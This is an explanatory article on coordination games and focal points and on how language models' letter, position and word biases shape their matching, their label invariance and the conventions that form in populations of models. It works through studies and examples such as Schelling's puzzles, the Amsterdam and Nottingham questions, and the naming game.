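# Action labels as hidden focal points in games between language models

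## Coordination games, focal points and what a label is

In a coordination game, players gain by matching their choices. In the smallest useful case, two agents sit in separate rooms, unable to talk, and each must press one of two buttons, A or B. If both press the same button, each receives one point; otherwise, neither receives anything. Matching on A earns the same as matching on B, so the payoffs give neither agent a reason to press one button rather than the other.

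People usually do better than chance at such problems because something other than the payoff makes one option stand out. Language models often do better than chance too. They may be responding to something the experimenter added only to name the actions, such as a letter, a place at the top of a list, or the associations of a word. A label is anything that identifies an action without changing its payoff. Much of the research on these games concerns how far language models rely on labels to coordinate, and whether they should.

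### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theorists write a small game as a payoff table. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet lists the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

| | Player 2 presses A | Player 2 presses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 presses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 presses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, possibly random, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. The button game has three. In the first, both players press A, and in the second, both press B. To find the third, suppose that player 2 presses A with probability q. Player 1 then earns an average of q points by pressing A and 1 − q by pressing B,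 so player 1 is indifferent only when q is one half. The same reasoning applies to player 2. It is therefore also an equilibrium for each player to choose by tossing a fair coin, but each then earns half a point on average, compared with a full point in the other two equilibria.

Equilibrium reasoning thus rules out very little here, because any argument from the payoffs for pressing A becomes an equally good argument for pressing B when the letters are swapped. Some games with several equilibria don't have this problem. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes a stag hunt in which two friendly players get 5 each and two aggressive players get 2 each. Both pairs of choices are equilibria, but the payoffs favour the friendly one.

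In an anti-coordination game, players gain by choosing different actions. Myerson's example has two rivals for one piece of property. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both defer, both get 0, and if both claim, each loses 1. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player claims and the other defers. In the third, each player claims with probability 9/10, because claiming against such a rival earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as deferring. Players who cannot settle who the owner is therefore expect to gain nothing from the property. Myerson reads the game as a model of ownership, in which custom, law or a recognised leader decides who claims.

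### Focal points

The idea that something outside the payoffs can settle such a game goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store. It does not help him to guess where she would ordinarily go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called this a focal point, which is an outcome that players reach without communicating because it stands out to all of them. Salience is the degree to which an option stands out from the others. A focal point must be unique as well as prominent. If the store has several lost-and-found desks, the couple might go to different ones.

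Schelling tried some puzzles on what he described as an unscientific sample. Asked to name heads or tails and to match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for people tossing coins. In another puzzle, which is closer to the subject of labels, voters on a second ballot would win a reward for backing whoever got the majority. In one version, two candidates, Jones and Robinson, had tied for the lead on the first ballot. Schelling meant this version to show that a tie makes it hard to agree, but 16 of 18 respondents voted for Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier in the list.

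Schelling concluded from such cases that a theory of coordination games must take labels into account. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had used the term "labeling" for the naming of rows, columns and players, and a natural axiom says that labeling should not affect the outcome. Schelling rejected this axiom for coordination games because players can beat chance in them only by using names and associations that the mathematics leaves out. He also argued that players should use such details, and that those who follow a theory that ignores a detail from which both could profit will do worse than people with no theory. He noted that even an abstract payoff table "prejudices the choice", because it has a first row, a middle row and a last row. Choosing a railway station by coin toss helps Sherlock Holmes if he wants to keep Professor Moriarty from guessing it, but if he wants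 to meet someone, it limits the chance of meeting to one half.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trace the opposite view to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whose general theory of choosing among equilibria requires the same answer for two games that differ only in their labels. The argument for this requirement is that labels are often arbitrary, and a partner may have labelled the same game differently. The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on whether the players see the same labels and know that they do. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2013), in *Hidden symmetries and focal points*, formalize this by treating a game's description, or frame, as information about which actions the players can tell apart. They then look for focal points among the outcomes that respect whatever symmetry the description leaves.

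### How a language model picks an action

A language model receives a game as text. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games in this form. In one of them, the prompt offers "Option J" and "Option F" and explains that if both players choose J, each gets 3 points, and if both choose F, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the player who chose F gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The model then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities. The experimenter's program reads the drawn letter as the move.

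If A and B are the only tokens with any real chance, and their scores are a and b, the probability of A is

P(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Suppose the score of A exceeds that of B by 2.2. At temperature 1 the model outputs A about 90 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure is nearly 99 per cent, and as the temperature approaches zero the model outputs A every time. A model that reasons before answering generates the text of its reasoning by the same process, and the scores for the final letter then depend on that text as well.

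Under this procedure, the scores can differ even when the payoffs are equal. One cause is letter bias, a model's tendency to output one letter or word more often than another, whatever it stands for. Another is position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. LLaMA models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models towards B and C, while almost all of them underused D. When the letters were removed, the correct answers shifted towards first place across the models. Letter and position are therefore separate cues, and in this task the letters partly offset a tendency to put the correct answer near the top of the list.

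Experimenters can easily confuse a preference for a letter with a preference for a position. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice the chance rate, but D was always the last option, so a single ordering cannot show whether the letter or the position mattered. Its developers moved the answer texts among the slots and took a majority vote, which evens out both biases without telling them apart. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier work and reports that letters generally matter more than positions. It also cites a study in which 43 models leaned towards A even when the experimenters shuffled the options. Researchers have used two-by-two games to study the causes of these biases inside the models.

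The words used for the options can also bias a choice. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) told models to simulate a fair coin by answering "Heads" or "Tails". Several models came close to an even split in one language but gave almost only one side in another. When asked for a random whole number between −10 and 10, most models gave 3, 7, −3 and −7 too often. No answer to these tasks is more correct than the others, so they are closer to a tied coordination game than an exam question is.

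That difference matters when reading the more reassuring results on position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to thousands of exam questions at A, then at B, C and D, and measured how far accuracy moved. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the gap between the best and worst position reached 56.9 percentage points when the prompt included worked examples. For GPT-5.2 on the English questions it stayed between 2.2 and 8.1 points, and models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. But an exam question has a right answer, which can outweigh a bias without removing it. As an invented example, suppose that being correct adds 6 to an option's score and the letter A adds 2.2. At temperature 1, the model picks the correct one of two options 99.97 per cent of the time when it is A and 97.8 per cent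 of the time when it is B. If neither option is better than the other, the same letter bias makes the model pick A 90 per cent of the time.

Longer reasoning may not help much with a tie either. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, varied how much two open models reasoned about matching questions and found no clear improvement in coordination. The logs of the larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often contained elaborate arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled.

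The tilt is hidden because an experimenter who writes "Option J" and "Option F" picks those letters for their apparent lack of meaning, then analyses a payoff table that leaves them out. If two copies of a model match far more often than chance, the experimenter may credit them with reasoning about each other when the labels caused the match. The models' own accounts are a poor check. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of tests for social bias, examined answers that models had described as random choices. For two of the models, between 65 and 98 per cent of these answers, depending on the data set, favoured the same kind of target, whereas random choice would give about half. The pull came from the content of the options, not their letters, but the result shows that a model's claim to have chosen randomly is weak evidence that it did. Commercial services rarely reveal the model's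 probabilities, as *GYROval* points out, so the experimenter usually has to look for the tilt by sampling repeatedly and changing the labels.

### Relabelling and label invariance

A symmetry of a game is a way of exchanging actions that leaves every payoff where it was. If both players in the button game exchange A and B, the payoff table comes out the same. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, use Nash's definition, which also allows the players to change places. When the players stay where they are, a symmetry is a one-to-one map φ from each player's actions to that same player's actions such that

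uᵢ(a₁, a₂) = uᵢ(φ(a₁), φ(a₂))

for each player i and every pair of actions, where uᵢ is that player's payoff.

Relabelling changes the names or order of actions while keeping every payoff attached to the same underlying action. It is also a one-to-one map that preserves payoffs, but between the actions of the original game and those of the renamed one. The payoff table can look different afterwards. In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, two players each pull lever 1 or lever 2, and they earn 1 for pulling the same lever and −1 otherwise. If the numbers are swapped on the second player's levers only, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) now earn 1. The table then shows an anti-coordination game, although the levers work as before.

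Label invariance is the property that the probability of choosing an underlying action stays the same under relabelling. If G is the original game and φ(G) the relabelled one, it requires

P(φ(a) in φ(G)) = P(a in G)

for every action a and every relabelling φ.

In a matching game with m identical options, label invariance implies that a model must choose every option with equal probability. Suppose a prompt lists the options by letter and states that any match pays one point. If we swap the letters A and B between two underlying options for both players, the prompt stays word for word the same, so the model gives each letter the same probability as before. But the option that used to be called A is now called B, so its probability has changed from P(A) to P(B). Label invariance requires these to be equal. The same argument applies to every pair of options, so each has probability 1/m. Two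 players who choose independently then both pick a particular option with probability 1/m², and match on any option with probability m × 1/m² = 1/m, which is one half with two options and one tenth with ten.

Players can still coordinate under label invariance if the payoffs distinguish an action. In a game that Tewolde and colleagues use, two players earn 12 points each if they both choose yellow, both blue or both green, 10 each if they both choose red, and nothing if their colours differ. Players who cannot rely on the names of the colours must treat the three 12-point options alike, so if they choose among those, they match a third of the time and average 4 points each. They do better if both choose red, which gives them 10 each. Without red, they could expect at most 4.

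Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries, so label invariance never rules out every equilibrium, though it may leave only poor ones. Tewolde and colleagues warn against imposing symmetry on a game without first examining it, but their examples also show that breaking symmetry can do harm. In the game of chicken, a player who searches for an equilibrium that breaks the symmetry may well settle on the one in which the other player yields. If both players do this, neither yields and each loses 10 points.

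### Two copies with a tilt towards A

Suppose that two copies of one model play the button game, that each outputs A with probability p, and that the sampling procedure makes the two draws independently. Both output A with probability p² and both output B with probability (1 − p)², so they match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

and differ with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 the first is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the second is 0.18. In a coordination game the copies look skilled. In an anti-coordination game that pays only for different choices, the same copies do much worse than two fair coins.

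Aharon and colleagues measure this kind of success with the coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. For 100 runs with 90 As and 10 Bs, the index is (90 × 89 + 10 × 9) / (100 × 99), or about 0.82.

Now suppose the buttons are physical objects, one on the left and one on the right, and the experimenter decides for each copy which one to call A. The copies still output the letter A nine times in ten. There are four ways to assign the names.

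| Left button's name for player 1 | Left button's name for player 2 | Player 1 presses left | Player 2 presses left | Both press the same button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| B | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| A | B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| B | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Shared relabelling, in which all players see the same new labels, moves the pair between the top two rows. Each copy's probability of pressing the left button falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which violates label invariance, but the matching rate stays at 0.82. An experimenter who records only how often the copies match will therefore miss the change.

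Independent relabelling draws the labels separately for each player, so a label does not reliably refer to the same button for both. All four rows are then equally likely, and the matching rate is the average of 0.82, 0.82, 0.18 and 0.18, which is 0.5. The rate is 0.5 whatever the size of the tilt, because each button is equally likely to be called A, and so a player who prefers one letter is equally likely to press either button. With m identical options, the rate falls to 1/m for the same reason.

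Shared relabelling tests whether the label determines which action the players take, while independent relabelling tests whether their success depends on having labels in common. A fall to 0.5 under independent relabelling doesn't indicate poor reasoning, because no pair of players could match identical buttons more often than that without a shared cue. If the rate stays above 0.5, the players still share some cue. For example, if an experimenter redraws the letters but always prints the left button first, both players can still coordinate on position.

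Which test is more informative about a real pair of agents depends on how the agents get their options. Two agents that read the same numbered list share its labels, so they may coordinate well by picking the first item. But if each agent's own software numbers the options, the first item on one list may be the last on the other, and two agents that pick the first item will match only by chance.

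## Schelling's matching questions put to people and to language models

Most of the people Schelling asked to match a partner on heads or tails said heads. They may have reasoned that a partner would expect heads, or they may simply favour heads whenever anyone asks. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs to know what people answer when they have nobody to match. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, made that comparison with open questions, such as naming a flower or a year. One group gave any answer they liked, and another tried to match a partner's answer.

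| Question | Commonest answer among people trying to match | Share of people answering freely | Share of people trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose | 35% | 67% |
| Any year | 1990 | 7% | 61% |
| Any colour | Red | 33% | 59% |
| Any positive number | 1 | 5% | 40% |

People trying to match did more than repeat the answers that were popular among people choosing freely. Blue was the most common colour in the free group, at 39 per cent, but only 28 per cent of the matching group chose it. The most common number in the free group was 7, but the matching group preferred 1, which few people had chosen freely. Counting only matches on 1, 2, 7 and 10, two people from the free group would name the same number about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for two people from the matching group.

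### Pick, guess and coordinate

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, added a "guess" instruction between "pick" and "coordinate". They put 14 multiple-choice questions to people in Amsterdam and another 14 to people in Nottingham, with samples of around 50. Under "pick", people chose whatever they liked. Under "guess", they tried to name what a randomly assigned partner had picked. Under "coordinate", they tried to choose the same option as a partner who was trying to do the same.

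If people often match under "pick", they share a habit or a taste, because none of them has a reason to think about the others. If their answers change under "guess", they believe other people's habits differ from their own. Any further change under "coordinate" must come from the partner now trying to match as well, since nothing else has changed.

The measure of success is again the coordination index, the chance that two players drawn at random match. If n players choose among m options, and nⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

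CI = Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If ten players split 7–3 between two options, the coordination index (CI) is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 48/90, or 0.53, only slightly above the 0.5 or so that coin tosses would give. The normalised coordination index (NCI) multiplies CI by the number of options, m, so that random choice scores about 1 for any m and perfect agreement scores m. The 7–3 split has an NCI of 1.07.

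The same split shows why reasoning about a partner should help even identical players. Suppose each of the ten picks the first option 70 per cent of the time out of habit. If they all know this, each does best by always choosing the first option, and the index rises from 0.53 to 1. So when a group scores well below the maximum, and about the same under "pick" and "coordinate", most of its matching probably comes from habit.

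### Levels of reasoning and team reasoning

Economists have two main explanations of how people go from picking an option to coordinating on one with a partner. Cognitive hierarchy theory starts with players who ignore their partner and pick whatever stands out to them. An option that attracts many of these players has primary salience. A player one level up expects such a partner and chooses what that partner would pick, a player at the next level responds to that, and so on. In team reasoning, each player looks for a rule that would serve both players well if both followed it, and then follows it.

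Level-based reasoning and team reasoning can lead to different answers. Participants in Amsterdam saw the options Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. If Berlin is the city most people would pick, then a player one level up chooses Berlin, and so do players at every higher level. A team reasoner notices that the rule "choose a capital" leaves four options, while "choose the city that is not a capital" leaves only Mannheim. Only 17 per cent of participants guessed that another person had picked Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when they were trying to match, which is hard to explain by beliefs about what people pick.

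The Nottingham experiment had the opposite result. Participants saw the names Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and 51 per cent guessed Paris and 61 per cent chose it when trying to coordinate, although Calais was the only one that was not a capital. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one of their experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

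The payoffs also affect which kind of reasoning people use. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) studied games with three equilibria. Two were equivalent to each other, and the third was the best choice for a team. People reasoned as a team more readily when the third paid the two players more equally than the others, and less readily when one of the others would have paid both players more.

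Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, took a lower view of people's skill. They offered students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same name as a partner from a list of three. Two of the names were American presidents and the third was a Chinese city, so the city was always the odd one out by category. They varied how famous the names were and explicitly asked a separate group to find the option that was different from the others. The table gives the percentage who chose the city.

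| Options | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Find the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 48 | 46 | 64 | 87 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 40 | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 27 | 16 | 22 | 80 |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 71 | 76 | 74 | 94 |

When the options were two obscure presidents and a less famous city, Tianjin, most people coordinated on Tianjin, and the normalised index was 1.41. When all three names were famous, the index was 0.98, no better than chance, although nearly everyone could find the odd one out when asked. The famous names seem to have led people to think about which one a partner would find most prominent, a question with no clear answer.

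The students could not have used position to coordinate. Each received the names on face-down cards, shuffled them for fifteen seconds and then turned them over. This relabelled the positions independently for each student but left the names in common. The instructions explained that a partner's cards could be in a different order, so the students had no reason to try "the first one" as a rule.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions for language models

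Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. They ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders. They listed the options in the prompt, each worth the same number of points, and for "guess" and "coordinate" they also told the model that its partner was another language model. The table shows the normalised index, averaged over the questions, for people, three Llama models with 70 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 72 billion.

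| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In the "coordinate" rows, the models do about as well as people or better. Aharon and colleagues write that people outperform the models in Nottingham, but in these rows Llama is ahead of people there and Qwen is just behind.

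The models do less well when the two instructions are compared. People in Nottingham barely beat chance when picking and gained 0.98 when they tried to match. Llama gained 0.29 and Qwen 0.15. In Amsterdam the gains were 0.73 for people, 0.22 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. Most of the models' agreement was therefore already present when the prompt mentioned no partner. With five options, Llama's 2.21 under "pick" in Nottingham means that two runs matched about 44 per cent of the time, which left plenty of room for more agreement. Aharon and colleagues attribute the Llama family's high scores to the low diversity of its output. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond more strongly to the instruction to match.

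### What the shuffled lists leave open

Aharon and colleagues used three orders to keep the order of the options from influencing the results. Whether this worked depends on which runs the index compares, and they do not specify whether matched players saw the same order. They say they merged the outputs within each model family and computed the index on the merged data, which suggests that some pairs saw the same order and others did not. The prompts did not mention that a partner's list might be in a different order.

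This matters because a player can get a high score without reading the options. Imagine a program that always takes the first of five items. If the index compares only runs with the same order, the program matches every time and scores the maximum of 5. If it compares only runs with different random orders, two runs match when both shuffles happen to put the same item first. That happens one time in five, so the program scores 1, the same as chance. If all the runs are in one pool and the whole family saw the same three orders, about a third of the pairs share an order. The matching rate is then roughly

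1/3 + 2/3 × 1/5 = 0.47,

which is a normalised index of about 2.3.

Llama and Qwen scored between 1.77 and 2.50. These averages alone don't separate agreement due to the words from agreement due to the order of the list. They also don't measure how well two models would do if each saw the list in its own order, as the students with shuffled cards did. A score that counted only pairs with different orders would measure that.

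Taking the first item works perfectly as a rule if both players read the same list and both know it. The models often explained their use of the rule by saying that another language model would probably do the same. Aharon and colleagues call the rule largely uninformative and say that people rarely use it, but Schelling's voters seem to have used something like it when they chose Jones over Robinson. A model that had only this prompt could reasonably suppose that its partner was reading the same text.

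### Saturday night, Florida and the year 2000

The answers to individual questions show that the words did affect the models' choices, though often not in the way they affect people's. One Nottingham question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly divided between two answers. Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. That is a good rule for a team because it singles out one option, but few human partners would think of it.

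Aharon and colleagues tried a "culture" prompt, in which they told the model that it was in Nottingham or Amsterdam and that any partner was a person from the same city. With this prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time on the question about times of the week, and their normalised index under "coordinate" was 4.74, close to the maximum of 5. Across all the Amsterdam questions, the prompt raised Qwen's average score under "coordinate" from 1.92 to 2.80 and Llama's from 2.24 to 2.59.

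The mention of a city and its people seems to have made one answer stand out, whether or not the model had anyone to match, so the gain need not come from better reasoning about the partner. The prompt raised Qwen's Amsterdam score even more under "pick", from 1.77 to 2.98, and the models scored 4.67 under "pick" on the question about times of the week. In the tasks with a partner, the prompt also replaced another language model with a human, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the culture from that of the partner.

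The culture prompt, which told the models about Nottingham, did not improve their scores on some questions. One of these offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match strongly favoured Florida, while the models almost always took the first option. A different prompt, which recommended an option entirely unlike the others, led the models to Ontario, the only option outside the United States and the odd one out, like Tianjin in the list of presidents. With this prompt, they scored 4.96 under "pick" and 4.75 under "guess", but only 2.86 under "coordinate", almost the same as people's 2.88.

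A question about prizes gave a similar result. The options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to match chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The models scored slightly higher, 2.8, when they were only picking an option. When the prompt recommended choosing the most distinctive option, their score under "coordinate" rose to 3.25, and they most often chose to win nothing.

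Models can therefore have a high index among themselves and still coordinate very poorly with people, because Ontario and Florida never match. Aharon and colleagues tested this by mixing answers from people with answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. For the Nottingham "coordinate" questions, the mixed group's normalised index was 0.87 lower than that of people alone. This gap grew to 1.04 with the prompt that recommended a distinctive option and shrank to 0.49 with the culture prompt. In Amsterdam the gap was 0.54 with neither prompt and 0.09 with the culture prompt, and the mixed group did as well as people alone when the prompt recommended a distinctive option. How well that advice suits a model with a human partner therefore depends on the people and the questions, and it fits the choice of Mannheim in Amsterdam better than the choice of Paris in Nottingham.

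More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-oss-120B has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and when it reasoned for longer it often still chose the first item of a shuffled list. Under the culture prompt, the high setting also led it to overlook simple answers. On the question about years, it often chose 1978, when the football club Nottingham Forest won the league, although 2000 was the obvious choice for people. On a question about colours, it chose red because red is the club's colour. Red may well have been a good answer, since it was the most common choice among people trying to match on any colour in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, but reasoning about football was unnecessary.

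### Five models and 75 prompts

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller test that avoids the problem of list order because the models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The test gave five reasoning models from different companies 75 short prompts, such as "An island" or "A surprising word". A model earned one point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, up to 4 points per prompt. The instructions explained the scoring and told the models to choose what the others would choose.

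GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches per prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 averaged 1.71, DeepSeek-R1 1.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.64. On average, any two models gave the same answer on about 43 per cent of the prompts. The models could write anything, so chance is not a useful comparison.

All five models answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10. Four gave Springfield as a minor town in the USA, and four gave the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an unusual phrase. Grok did less well on some easy prompts. It answered "llama" for an animal, where the others said dog or cat, and "Grok" for an AI model. Some of the misses may reflect the set-up rather than the models' ability to coordinate. One reader pointed out that the answers to "A rich man" included "and a poor man" and "camel through the eye of a needle", as if some models were continuing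 the phrase instead of answering.

Another reader objected that the matches showed "shared bias, not mutual reasoning", because models trained on similar text give similar answers and the experiment could not distinguish this from coordination. The author replied with an extract from Claude's reasoning about "An island", in which the model looks for an answer that other models would converge on and uses the term "Schelling point", though the prompt had not. The extract is good evidence that the model understood the task, but weaker evidence that this understanding changed its answer, since GPT-oss-120B also reasoned at length about its partner before choosing the first item on the list.

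The test lacks a "pick" condition, and the author agreed that it would be interesting to run the prompts again without mentioning scores or other models. The condition is clearly needed for 7, because *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that models also give 7 too often when asked for a random number with no partner. The answers to "A minor lake" are more suggestive, because all five models wrote "pond", whereas a model with nobody to match would more naturally name a lake. This looks like the shift from 7 to 1 among the people who tried to match on a positive number, but without the free answers nobody can be sure that the models shifted at all.

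### How alike models are when nothing rewards matching

Other research shows that models resemble one another without any incentive to do so. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the answers of more than 70 models to open-ended questions and found that models from different families often gave strikingly similar replies, sometimes sharing long passages. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, the metaphors fell into two main clusters. Possible causes include shared sources of training data and training on text written by other models, but the companies disclose too little to confirm either.

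*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that the measurement method produced part of this similarity. The earlier work turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. Two metaphors about time score as similar under this method because they share a topic, even if they express different ideas. The newer study therefore used as its baseline pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt but expressed different ideas. Answers in the original data still passed the threshold for high similarity two to three times as often as those pairs did, so answering the same prompt accounted for much of the convergence but by no means all of it.

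In a matching game, this shared tendency could produce a good deal of agreement before any model thinks about a partner. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama and Qwen matched a little more often when Aharon and colleagues told them to coordinate than when told to pick. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), an experiment with coordination games, classifies the reasons that models give. Its coding scheme has separate categories for a model that gives the first answer to come to mind, one that gives what would come to the other player's mind, one that expects its partner to be guessing in turn, and one that looks for an option obvious to anybody with a coordination problem, such as the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris.

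These categories correspond closely to picking, guessing, the higher levels of a cognitive hierarchy and something like team reasoning. But they classify what a model writes, and a model could write that the Eiffel Tower is the obvious place to meet even if it would have named the Eiffel Tower with no partner to match. To find out, an experimenter has to remove the partner from the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

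## How populations of language models settle on one letter

The matching questions in the last section gave each model one attempt and no feedback. Agents that play repeatedly have another cue, which is the letter that matched last time. A whole group may end up using the same letter. That letter is then a convention, a shared choice among equally good alternatives that works only if others follow it. Any letter would work equally well, but groups of language models settle on some letters far more often than others, even when single agents show no preference for them.

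### The naming game

The usual model of this process is the naming game, which goes back to Luc Steels's work in the 1990s on how artificial agents could build a shared vocabulary. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) adapted it to groups of 24 copies of one language model.

1. A program draws two of the 24 agents at random.
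2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters and a record of its last five interactions, with its own letter, its partner's letter and the points earned.
3. Each agent names a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to each agent's record and drops the oldest entry once there are more than five.

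The program shuffles the list for each agent at every interaction, so the agents cannot coordinate on a position in the list. The prompt describes a two-player game. It does not mention a population or changes of partner, and nothing in it rewards agreement across the group.

At the start the agents rarely match, since they have ten letters to choose from and no history. Several letters remain in use for a while until one spreads quickly through the group. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this took about 15 population rounds of 24 interactions each. Llama 2, the fourth model tested, was slower. Groups of Llama 3 agents also reached agreement with 200 agents, or with all 26 letters on the list.

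### Which letters won

Populations of Llama 3 settled on A when the list contained the whole alphabet. This is unsurprising, because single agents with an empty memory also chose A far more often than any other letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues then offered Llama 3 two names at a time and ran each pair 40 times.

| Names offered | Winner | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 of 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 of 40 |
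| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 of 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 of 40 |

The result for F and J is much weaker evidence of bias than the other three. If each letter had an even chance of winning a run, the probability that F would win at least 24 of 40 runs is

P(K ≥ 24) = Σₖ₌₂₄⁴⁰ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13,

where K is the number of runs that F wins and C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs those are. J could equally have been the lucky letter, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is about 0.27. For a 40–0 split in either direction it is 2/2⁴⁰, or about one in 550 billion. The runs with F and J do not rule out a bias either. A population that settled on F 70 per cent of the time would still produce 24 or fewer wins for F in roughly one set of 40 runs out of nine.

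The same caution applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with which M beat Q in only 26 of 40 runs. If both letters were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. By comparison, M won all 40 runs with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2.

### A preference that needs a memory

A population of language models can favour one convention even though its members, tested alone, do not. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. To check whether the cause was letter bias in single choices, which the next section examines, they repeatedly asked agents with an empty memory to choose between Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times and Q 4,921 times, which is within the range of chance.

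Llama 3's preference for M must have arisen after the first round. In the mathematical version of the naming game with two names, even a slight individual bias leads the group to the favoured name, so a first-round preference too small to detect might still matter. But Llama 3 chose Q slightly more often than M in its first round (2,565 times against 2,435), and M still won every run.

A difference in how agents treat the two letters becomes visible when they have a history. If an agent running on Llama 3.1 played M against its partner's Q, and then Q against M, it next plays M with probability 0.848. If the two letters are swapped throughout that history, label invariance implies that the agent should next play Q with probability 0.848, but the measured probability is 0.451.

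A relabelling of this game must change the letters in the agent's memory as well as those on the list. A first-round test cannot detect the failure because the agent's memory is still empty. The next table shows this pair of histories and the other three mirror-image pairs that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured at the third interaction. If label invariance held, the last two columns would be equal.

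| Agent's first two interactions | Next choice | Probability if that letter is M | Probability if that letter is Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches, with the agent changing letter in between | Partner's last letter | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| A match, then a mismatch | Partner's last letter | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| A mismatch, then a match | The letter that matched | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Two matches on one letter | The same letter | 0.999 | 0.989 |

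M has the advantage in every row, and the first row accounts for nearly four fifths of the total difference. If all eight histories are equally common, agents say M 56.3 per cent of the time at the third interaction. At the second interaction they said it 48.7 per cent of the time, so even a test that gave the agents one round of memory would have led to the wrong prediction that Q would win.

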